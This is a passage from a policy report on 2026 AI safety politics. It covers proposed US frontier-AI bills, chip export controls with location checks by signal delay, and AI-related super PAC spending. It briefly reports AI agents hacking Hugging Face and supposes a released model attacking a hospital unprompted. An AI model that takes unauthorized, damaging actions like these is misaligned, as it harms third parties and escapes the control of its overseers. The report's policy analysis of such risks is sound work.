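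Under FRONTIER, a licensed verifier would examine how the company handles both dangers. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk to cover developing and using a model as well as deploying it, so the company could not ignore the internal research. But no federal standard would set a limit on acceptable risk, and the company could go ahead on December 1 unless the government intervened. The July text would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development or deployment.

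MONITOR would reverse the default by barring the company from selling the model until the government had approved it. A late report from the verifier would therefore delay the launch. The company could probably still begin its internal research in October, since the approval requirement applies to release.

Under SAFE, government evaluators already working inside the company would test the model in October, before the company's own researchers could use it. The model would have to meet federal standards, and the secretary could block its release. CAISI might already have limited how much of the successor's design the company could leave to AI. If the company released the model and it later attacked a hospital without being told to, the hospital could hold the company liable.

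If the company finished the same model a year earlier, in October 2027, SAFE's evaluators and standards would not yet be in place, and the secretary would have only the emergency powers. To use them, the secretary would first have to learn of the danger, perhaps from a whistleblower or an incident report under state law.

### Objections and replies

The safety groups' main complaint about FRONTIER is that it lets companies keep setting the safety standard. The Washington Examiner article responds that reliable tests for the most dangerous abilities don't exist yet. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers, makes a related argument in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. He expects fixed rules to fall behind the technology and a competitive market of accountable verifiers to keep up. The risk of rules falling behind is a good reason to let a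 regulator revise its standards often, but a weaker reason to have no binding standards. Competition could also make verifiers lenient if developers choose and pay them, as Bullock warned about Illinois.

Industry groups worry about confidentiality. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data sharing in the earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner. The objection is stronger against SAFE, which would put federal employees inside the companies. Maloy presents outside checking as a reasonable condition for deploying such powerful systems widely. Congress could reduce the risk of leaks by setting strict penalties for officials, but a foreign intelligence service might still find a federal evaluator easier to recruit than a company engineer.

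SAFE's limits on research raise two other problems. There is no agreed measure of how fast a model's abilities are growing, and limits on American laboratories could help Chinese ones. The draft partly addresses the first problem by letting CAISI limit inputs such as computing power, which a regulator can measure. The second is a long-standing objection to unilateral restraint, and it is stronger against research limits than against a disclosure law. The employees who signed the July statement wanted an international effort for that reason.

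A licensing system like MONITOR's could delay harmless models if the regulator had too few staff, and an administration could approve its friends' models faster than its critics'. Supporters can reply that the developer knows most about a model and should have to show it is safe. They can also point out that the federal government already intervenes in releases without a statute. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A law would at least let Congress set the criteria and let companies challenge refusals.

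None of the three bills would give the industry the single set of national rules it wants. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law can help only if it replaces state rules. Support for a federal minimum that states could exceed is not limited to Democrats, however, as Maloy, a Republican, praised SAFE for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards.

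A federal floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, also matters because of SAFE's slow start. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations in January. Hashim and colleagues think the states are most likely to act fast, and none of the three federal bills would stop California from doing so.

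### The White House, the new Congress and the lobbyists

The Trump administration moved faster than Congress by making its own arrangements with developers. Roll Call reported that Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives.

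The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and asked Emil Michael, an official, to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

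An opponent of legislation can argue that these arrangements make a new law unnecessary. They do work quickly, and the auditors' deadline comes before Congress could realistically pass a law. But a president can drop the arrangements just as quickly. In September, Schiff argued for a statute in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but said that only legislation could require every company to accept them.

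The three bills will die when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair it. Her October framework gives the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Safety groups therefore have good reason to lobby her staff on SAFE's provisions for government evaluators.

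They will also need Republicans, both to reach 60 votes in the Senate and to win over a Republican president. Seven of the 26 founding members of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans. A caucus cannot advance a bill, but lobbyists can use its membership list to find potential sponsors. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. He might therefore support the emergency powers in SAFE, even if he rejects the rest of the draft.

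Industry lobbyists will meet the same members of Congress. The industry's lobbying budget reached a record $130 million in 2025. With a similar budget, it can afford enough lawyers to comment on every clause of all three bills, while a safety group with eight employees has to choose which clauses to defend.

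## Campaigning for controls on AI chips

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 4, 2026, leaders in both chambers of Congress had agreed to put three bills on AI chips into the annual defense bill. The bills would keep Nvidia's most powerful chips out of China for at least 18 months, make companies track exported chips, and restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Safety groups support chip controls, but most of the votes for them come from politicians who want America to beat China.

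### Why advocates focus on chips

Officials can count AI chips and ask where they went, because chips are physical objects that companies have to manufacture, ship and power. Software is harder to track because anyone can copy it in seconds.

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. As Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, American companies such as Nvidia and AMD control the design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the equipment for chip factories. A government can therefore affect nearly every developer of frontier models by regulating a handful of companies.

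The number of chips a developer has also gives a rough idea of what it can train. Nvidia's H200 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 applies.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on export licenses. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a restricted country applies to BIS and identifies the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve the sale, while under "case-by-case review" it has no default answer.

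The Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China in 2022. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the limits. The Trump administration banned H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

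The current rules date from January 2026. Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips need a license for export to China, and BIS reviews each application individually. The seller must certify that its customer screens users to keep out the Chinese military, and sales of each chip to China may not exceed half its US sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also need a license, but the administration's policy is to refuse it.

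Khawam reports that the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. By the calculation above, that is enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Critics also doubt the certificates, because a buyer can move a chip once it is inside China.

### The bills

| Bill | What it would do | Position on December 4, 2026 |
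|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped from the final defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and let Congress review licenses for others | In the agreed defense package |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | In the agreed defense package |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | In the agreed defense package |
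| Remote Access Security Act | Help Commerce stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad | Similar language added to the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip sellers to serve US customers before exporting to China. The bill appealed to American companies' own need for chips. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense bill. According to Banks in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the act's core principles survived in the January license rule. His claim is partly fair because the rule ties exports to US sales, but the rule also opened the Chinese market to the H200.

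Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. He compared chips to weapons in the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), arguing that Congress should oversee sales of both. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Conservative groups, including the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, endorsed it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports restrictions on chip sales and has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

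The bill's opponents included David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill within two days, and two of them made the same typo. Khawam notes that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

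The House committee's text would have required the Commerce Department to refuse every license for the most powerful chips. For chips like the H200, the department would have had to notify Congress 30 days before approving a license. Congress could then have passed a resolution to block the sale, which the president could have vetoed. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has stopped a sale. The review period would therefore mainly delay sales and make them public, which makes the ban on the most powerful chips the stronger part of the bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that the defense package sets this ban at 18 months, whereas under the House text it would have lasted at least two years.

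To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as Legis1 reports, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The CAIS Action Fund supports the bill, as does FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign policy group. Companies that track sensitive shipments, which could gain business from it, also back it (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*).

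The MATCH Act applies earlier in the supply chain, to chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to align their export rules with America's. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could ask for US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of having to stop servicing them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Mike Rounds, would pay whistleblowers through a program at BIS. The Senate passed it unanimously, according to Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the House to follow quickly. Rewards suit an agency with few inspectors, because an employee of a smuggling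 company may know more about the smuggling than any customs officer.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

The Chip Security Act does not prescribe a technology. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which makes the Action Fund's case for the bill, favors timing a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

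No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most about 1,500 km from the server. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit for fiber is about 1,000 km. The shorter limit is reliable only if the whole route runs through fiber, since a radio link can be faster.

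A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km away. With a 20-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Guangzhou. The delay gives only a maximum distance because routers and indirect cables slow the signal down, so a late reply does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

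It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on when the border is close to the server. Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, and light makes the round trip in less than 2 milliseconds, a difference that ordinary network delays could easily hide.

Timing also can't show who is using a chip or what they are training. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data center would pass the test, since they are in Malaysia. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so the bill's supporters would allow on-site audits instead. The method also depends on nobody being able to extract the secret key. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in Shanghai could use it to answer from Singapore.

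### How the bills reached the defense package

Since July, the Senate's version of the defense bill had included chip controls that the House's version lacked. Beijing denounced the controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the controls (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The same approach had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

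A scandal then changed the politics of chip controls. In November Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

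House members questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later. At the hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*).

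The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the negotiators needed for the three bills shortly before the hearing began. But leaders had not yet released the final package, both chambers still had to vote on it, and Trump would then have to sign it.

Advocates can claim only part of the credit, because the spying allegations did more than any lobbying campaign to create the opportunity. But the bills already had sponsors, committee votes and tested wording by then, so leaders could act within weeks.

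### Nvidia's case

Khawam estimates that the ban on the best chips would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars to Nvidia. The immediate loss looks smaller because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s in China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. Advocates reply that demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere any chips it doesn't sell to China, but this argument holds only while the shortage lasts.

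The substitution argument is harder to dismiss. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they have to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which then have more money to improve their products. Sacks argued that America keeps more influence if Chinese AI depends on American hardware. If so, controls might slow China for a few years but leave it with a chip industry that American export rules can't restrict.

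Advocates answer that the Chinese government wants an independent chip industry anyway. It told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and it hesitated over the H200 even after the US approved sales. The Action Fund adds that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. That figure looks dated, since Khawam's numbers imply that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. Their reply is convincing for the next few years, when China will probably still be short of chips, but weaker for the 2030s.

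Tracking features also give hackers another possible way into a chip, because they answer messages from outside, and foreign buyers may suspect that the US government is using them to spy. The Action Fund answers that chips already transmit data such as temperature and power use, and that companies rather than the government would show where their chips are. But the group has also proposed hardware that stops working in unauthorized countries, so a foreign buyer could reasonably see location checks as a first step toward remote shutdown.

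Nvidia weakened this objection on November 30, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the law should require such tracking and who should check it.

### The alliance with security hawks

People worried about catastrophic risk have their own reasons for wanting chip controls. Governments would have fewer developers to supervise if fewer could train frontier models, and a larger American lead might let American companies slow down without being overtaken. Governments would also need to find and count chips to enforce a treaty limiting AI development, so location checks could one day help verify compliance.

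Security hawks want America to win the AI race. At the December hearing, Scott said "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mast's and Banks's versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act would both have Commerce or the administration produce an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Mast's version would also make it easier for American cloud companies to send chips to allied countries.

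The Action Fund argues for the Chip Security Act almost entirely in terms of rivalry with China. It even presents location checks as a way to export more chips, because BIS could approve sales to third countries with less fear of smuggling. A group worried about how fast AI is advancing might not want more chips exported.

The alliance has given safety groups near-unanimous committee votes, Republican chairs as sponsors and a place in a bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The groups rarely get such support from Congress, and no frontier model bill has advanced as far.

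But export controls do not limit how many chips American developers can buy, and may make more chips available to them. The controls would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. Groups that say America must win the AI race also strengthen the industry's main argument against domestic rules, and make it harder to ask Beijing for the cooperation a treaty would require.

Support for chip controls also doesn't reliably predict how a senator will vote on other AI bills. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, told the hearing that she would fight to rein in AI development in the next Congress. But she treated chip controls as a separate question, saying that people can oppose arming the Chinese military whatever they think of AI regulation.

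## Spending on elections

AI super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections, most of it in primaries. In November, the industry's main network lost three of its four close races. Most of the Democrats backed by the main safety network won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

### Why both sides turned to elections

In July 2025 the Senate voted to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. Leading the Future launched the next month with $100 million for candidates of both parties who favored light regulation. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, which had supported the ban, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

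Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's election strategy. In 2024 that industry's super PAC, Fairshake, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Spending heavily to defeat one candidate can frighten many legislators at once, while lobbyists have to persuade them one at a time.

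Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the industry was reacting to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that both sides use elections partly to send a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wants politicians to expect attacks if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and its opponents want them to expect help.

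Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network a few months later to provide that help. Some individual donors had the same motive. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want AI companies to silence candidates the way he thought crypto money had in 2024.

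### How the networks are built

Leading the Future is a super PAC that mainly passes money to other committees. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November. Of that, $20 million went to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network also includes Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) that runs ads for federal rather than state regulation, and Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers.

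*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Brockman later withheld what would have been a second gift of $25 million. Koltai puts the total from these donors and the firm at $125 million.

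Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at the center of the safety network. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. That PAC also raises money from people who work in AI, and has passed most of it to Jobs and Democracy. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

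Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, having given $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its three PACs should therefore have come from other donors, although funding a group's policy work can free its other money for campaigns.

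A few smaller super PACs work alongside Public First. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC.

The populist groups have different donors and mostly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and teachers' unions support, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October for its super PAC and 501(c)(4). Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, lead Tomorrow Together.

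### Why the published totals differ

Transformer's tracker and Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White, give the best estimates of spending on candidates. According to *About This Tracker*, Transformer's tracker collects federal filings every six hours and counts independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

Other published figures cover only one side or count money raised instead of money spent. Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) adds up spending by pro-AI groups, while Curi reported a total for their opponents. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives a fundraising figure supplied by Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors.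 The largest figure, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines the crypto and AI industries.

| Amount | What it counts | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Independent expenditures by AI super PACs: $27.9 million from the industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist groups | November 6 | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
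| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | November 4 | Sataua, from Tech Influence Watch |
| Over $29 million | Independent expenditures by pro-AI groups only | October 30 | Rouhandeh |
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | October 14 | Curi |
| Over $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by their own count | April 16 | Axios |
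| Over $80 million | Money raised by Public First Action, by its own count | Before Anthropic's July gift | Axios |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and individuals to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides | September 29 | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI groups together | November 4 | White |

The spending figures are more consistent than they look. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent about $170 million, which leaves about $80 million of the combined total for AI. The two trackers, Transformer and Tech Influence Watch, differ by $6.7 million. Almost a quarter of that gap comes from the South Carolina Senate race, where Transformer recorded $3.2 million of industry money and Tech Influence Watch recorded $4.8 million.

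The safety and populist groups therefore outspent the industry on candidates, even though the industry had raised more. The totals may change, because the committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on December 3. The totals also exclude general advertising about AI by Build American AI and Public First Action.

### The Bores race

The most expensive race was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First supported him.

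*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, 42 percent of their spending on primaries nationwide. Rogelberg's total is higher, at $27 million, including $19 million for Bores, because it also counts other safety super PACs. All outside groups combined spent more than $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

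Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, with $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the AI money may not have decided the race.

Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Public First had spent more than its rival but, as Kovacevich pointed out, could not say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

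Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could conclude from the race that the industry may spend $8 million on attacks, but that safety groups may spend even more in response, which would weaken the threat Leading the Future was trying to make.

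### The November results

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The table shows the main races that Sataua or White treated as competitive. Some of the money was for the candidate's primary.

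| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D), 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future network: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost to Sam Forstag (D), about 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future network: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D), about 46.8% to 50.1% |
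| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future network: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First network: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First network: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts beat Dan Osborn, an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First network: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
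| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First network: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |

Leading the Future won one competitive general-election race, in Florida's 25th District, where it supported Moskowitz, who won by five points. Its other wins were in safe seats. Gage writes that it lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but Sataua lists Florida's 25th among the most competitive races. The Alliance for a Better Future, Leading the Future's conservative ally, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

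According to Gage, the Democrats Public First backed won in November and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The winning Democrats included Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The losing Republicans included Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas. Ricketts was the main exception among the Republicans.

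The press reported that the populist groups had 11 wins out of 11. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. But both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in total. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The swing toward Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who is a Democrat.

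### Why a win rate misleads

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and one had lost. Many had never been in danger of losing. In Texas, where a primary goes to a runoff if no candidate wins more than half the vote, the group's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won without a runoff, so Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that their races had never been close.

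If a network backed 40 candidates who won safe seats and three who lost close races, it could advertise a 93 percent win rate despite having lost every race in which its money might have mattered.

Fairshake's record is a real example of this effect. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns.

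Supporting a candidate who will win anyway can make sense because the winner may remember the help. For a lobbyist, $250,000 spent on a future committee chair could be worth more than the same sum spent on a close race. But other politicians have little reason to fear a network that only backs favorites.

### Supporting allies or attacking opponents

By July 9, 2026, Public First's network had spent $20.3 million supporting candidates and $98,000 opposing them, according to Citation Needed. Leading the Future had spent $8 million, a third of its money, opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans.

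The partisan balance of spending on the safety side changed in the autumn, when the populist groups started to spend. Rouhandeh found that by late October groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

Attacks suit a group that wants to make industry money a liability, because the group only needs the industry's candidate to lose and does not have to find a good candidate of its own. But it has little control over who wins instead. Some Democrats told Guardrails Alliance that opposing members of their party could elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus's campaign committee defended Gomez as someone who had fought for AI safeguards.

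### One party or both

Leading the Future supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Public First also wanted allies in both parties, and in July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, would rather have Democrats take up the issue "boldly", because Republican leaders and the Trump administration disagree with most Americans on AI.

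Gage judges that Public First's strategy of backing Republicans did not succeed in 2026. That describes the results fairly, but Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so the results are weak evidence about whether the strategy was wrong. Public First will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

Some of Public First's allies may prove unreliable. Ricketts got $274,000 from Public First's network, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, about 50 times as much. Andreessen Horowitz has been one of Fairshake's largest donors and also funds Leading the Future. If Ricketts has to choose between these backers on a preemption bill, Public First's contribution gives him little reason to side with it. Public First could have reduced this risk by asking candidates, before it spent money on them, to commit publicly to particular safeguards.

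### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Think Big told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission told Republicans in Texas that Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both messages. Public First's committees also varied their message by audience, supporting Trump in some Texas advertisements and criticizing him in others.

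The networks had a practical reason to avoid AI in their advertisements, since one about Trump was more likely to sway a primary voter than one about frontier models. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

This approach is a weaker way to build support for a law. Voters who choose a candidate because of Trump have not endorsed AI safeguards, and the candidate has made no promise about AI that voters could hold them to at the next election. Most voters also do not know who paid for the advertisements, although the politician does.

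By November the industry had another reason to keep quiet about AI, because Andrews was attacking her opponent, Graham, over support from AI groups, using the nickname "Data Center Darline". In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future did advertise openly in favor of AI, warning that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. The group spent only $81,000, and its candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost.

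### What the groups plan for 2028

All three sides intend to continue spending. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and told reporters that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". It has argued that anyone serious about AI safety should build a broad coalition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

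Carson said of Public First's results, "We showed our might." He has promised that support for officials who back AI safeguards will continue in future years, which suggests that the network will keep helping allies in both parties.

Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If it succeeds, even friendly candidates will want to avoid Leading the Future's help. They may not be able to, because a super PAC can advertise for candidates without their permission.

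## Campaigning in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Far fewer people decide whether a bill advances in Britain and the European Union than in the United States, where a group whose bill fails in one state can try another and can spend millions to elect friendly legislators. The British government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so a bill that ministers oppose almost never becomes law. In the EU, only the European Commission can normally propose a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, can then amend the proposal and must agree on one text.

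### Where outsiders can change a law

| Stage | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before a bill exists | Party manifestos, ministers' consultations | The Commission's consultations and impact assessment |
| First amendments | Backbench MPs propose changes in committee | Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) propose changes in committee, and national officials do so in the Council |
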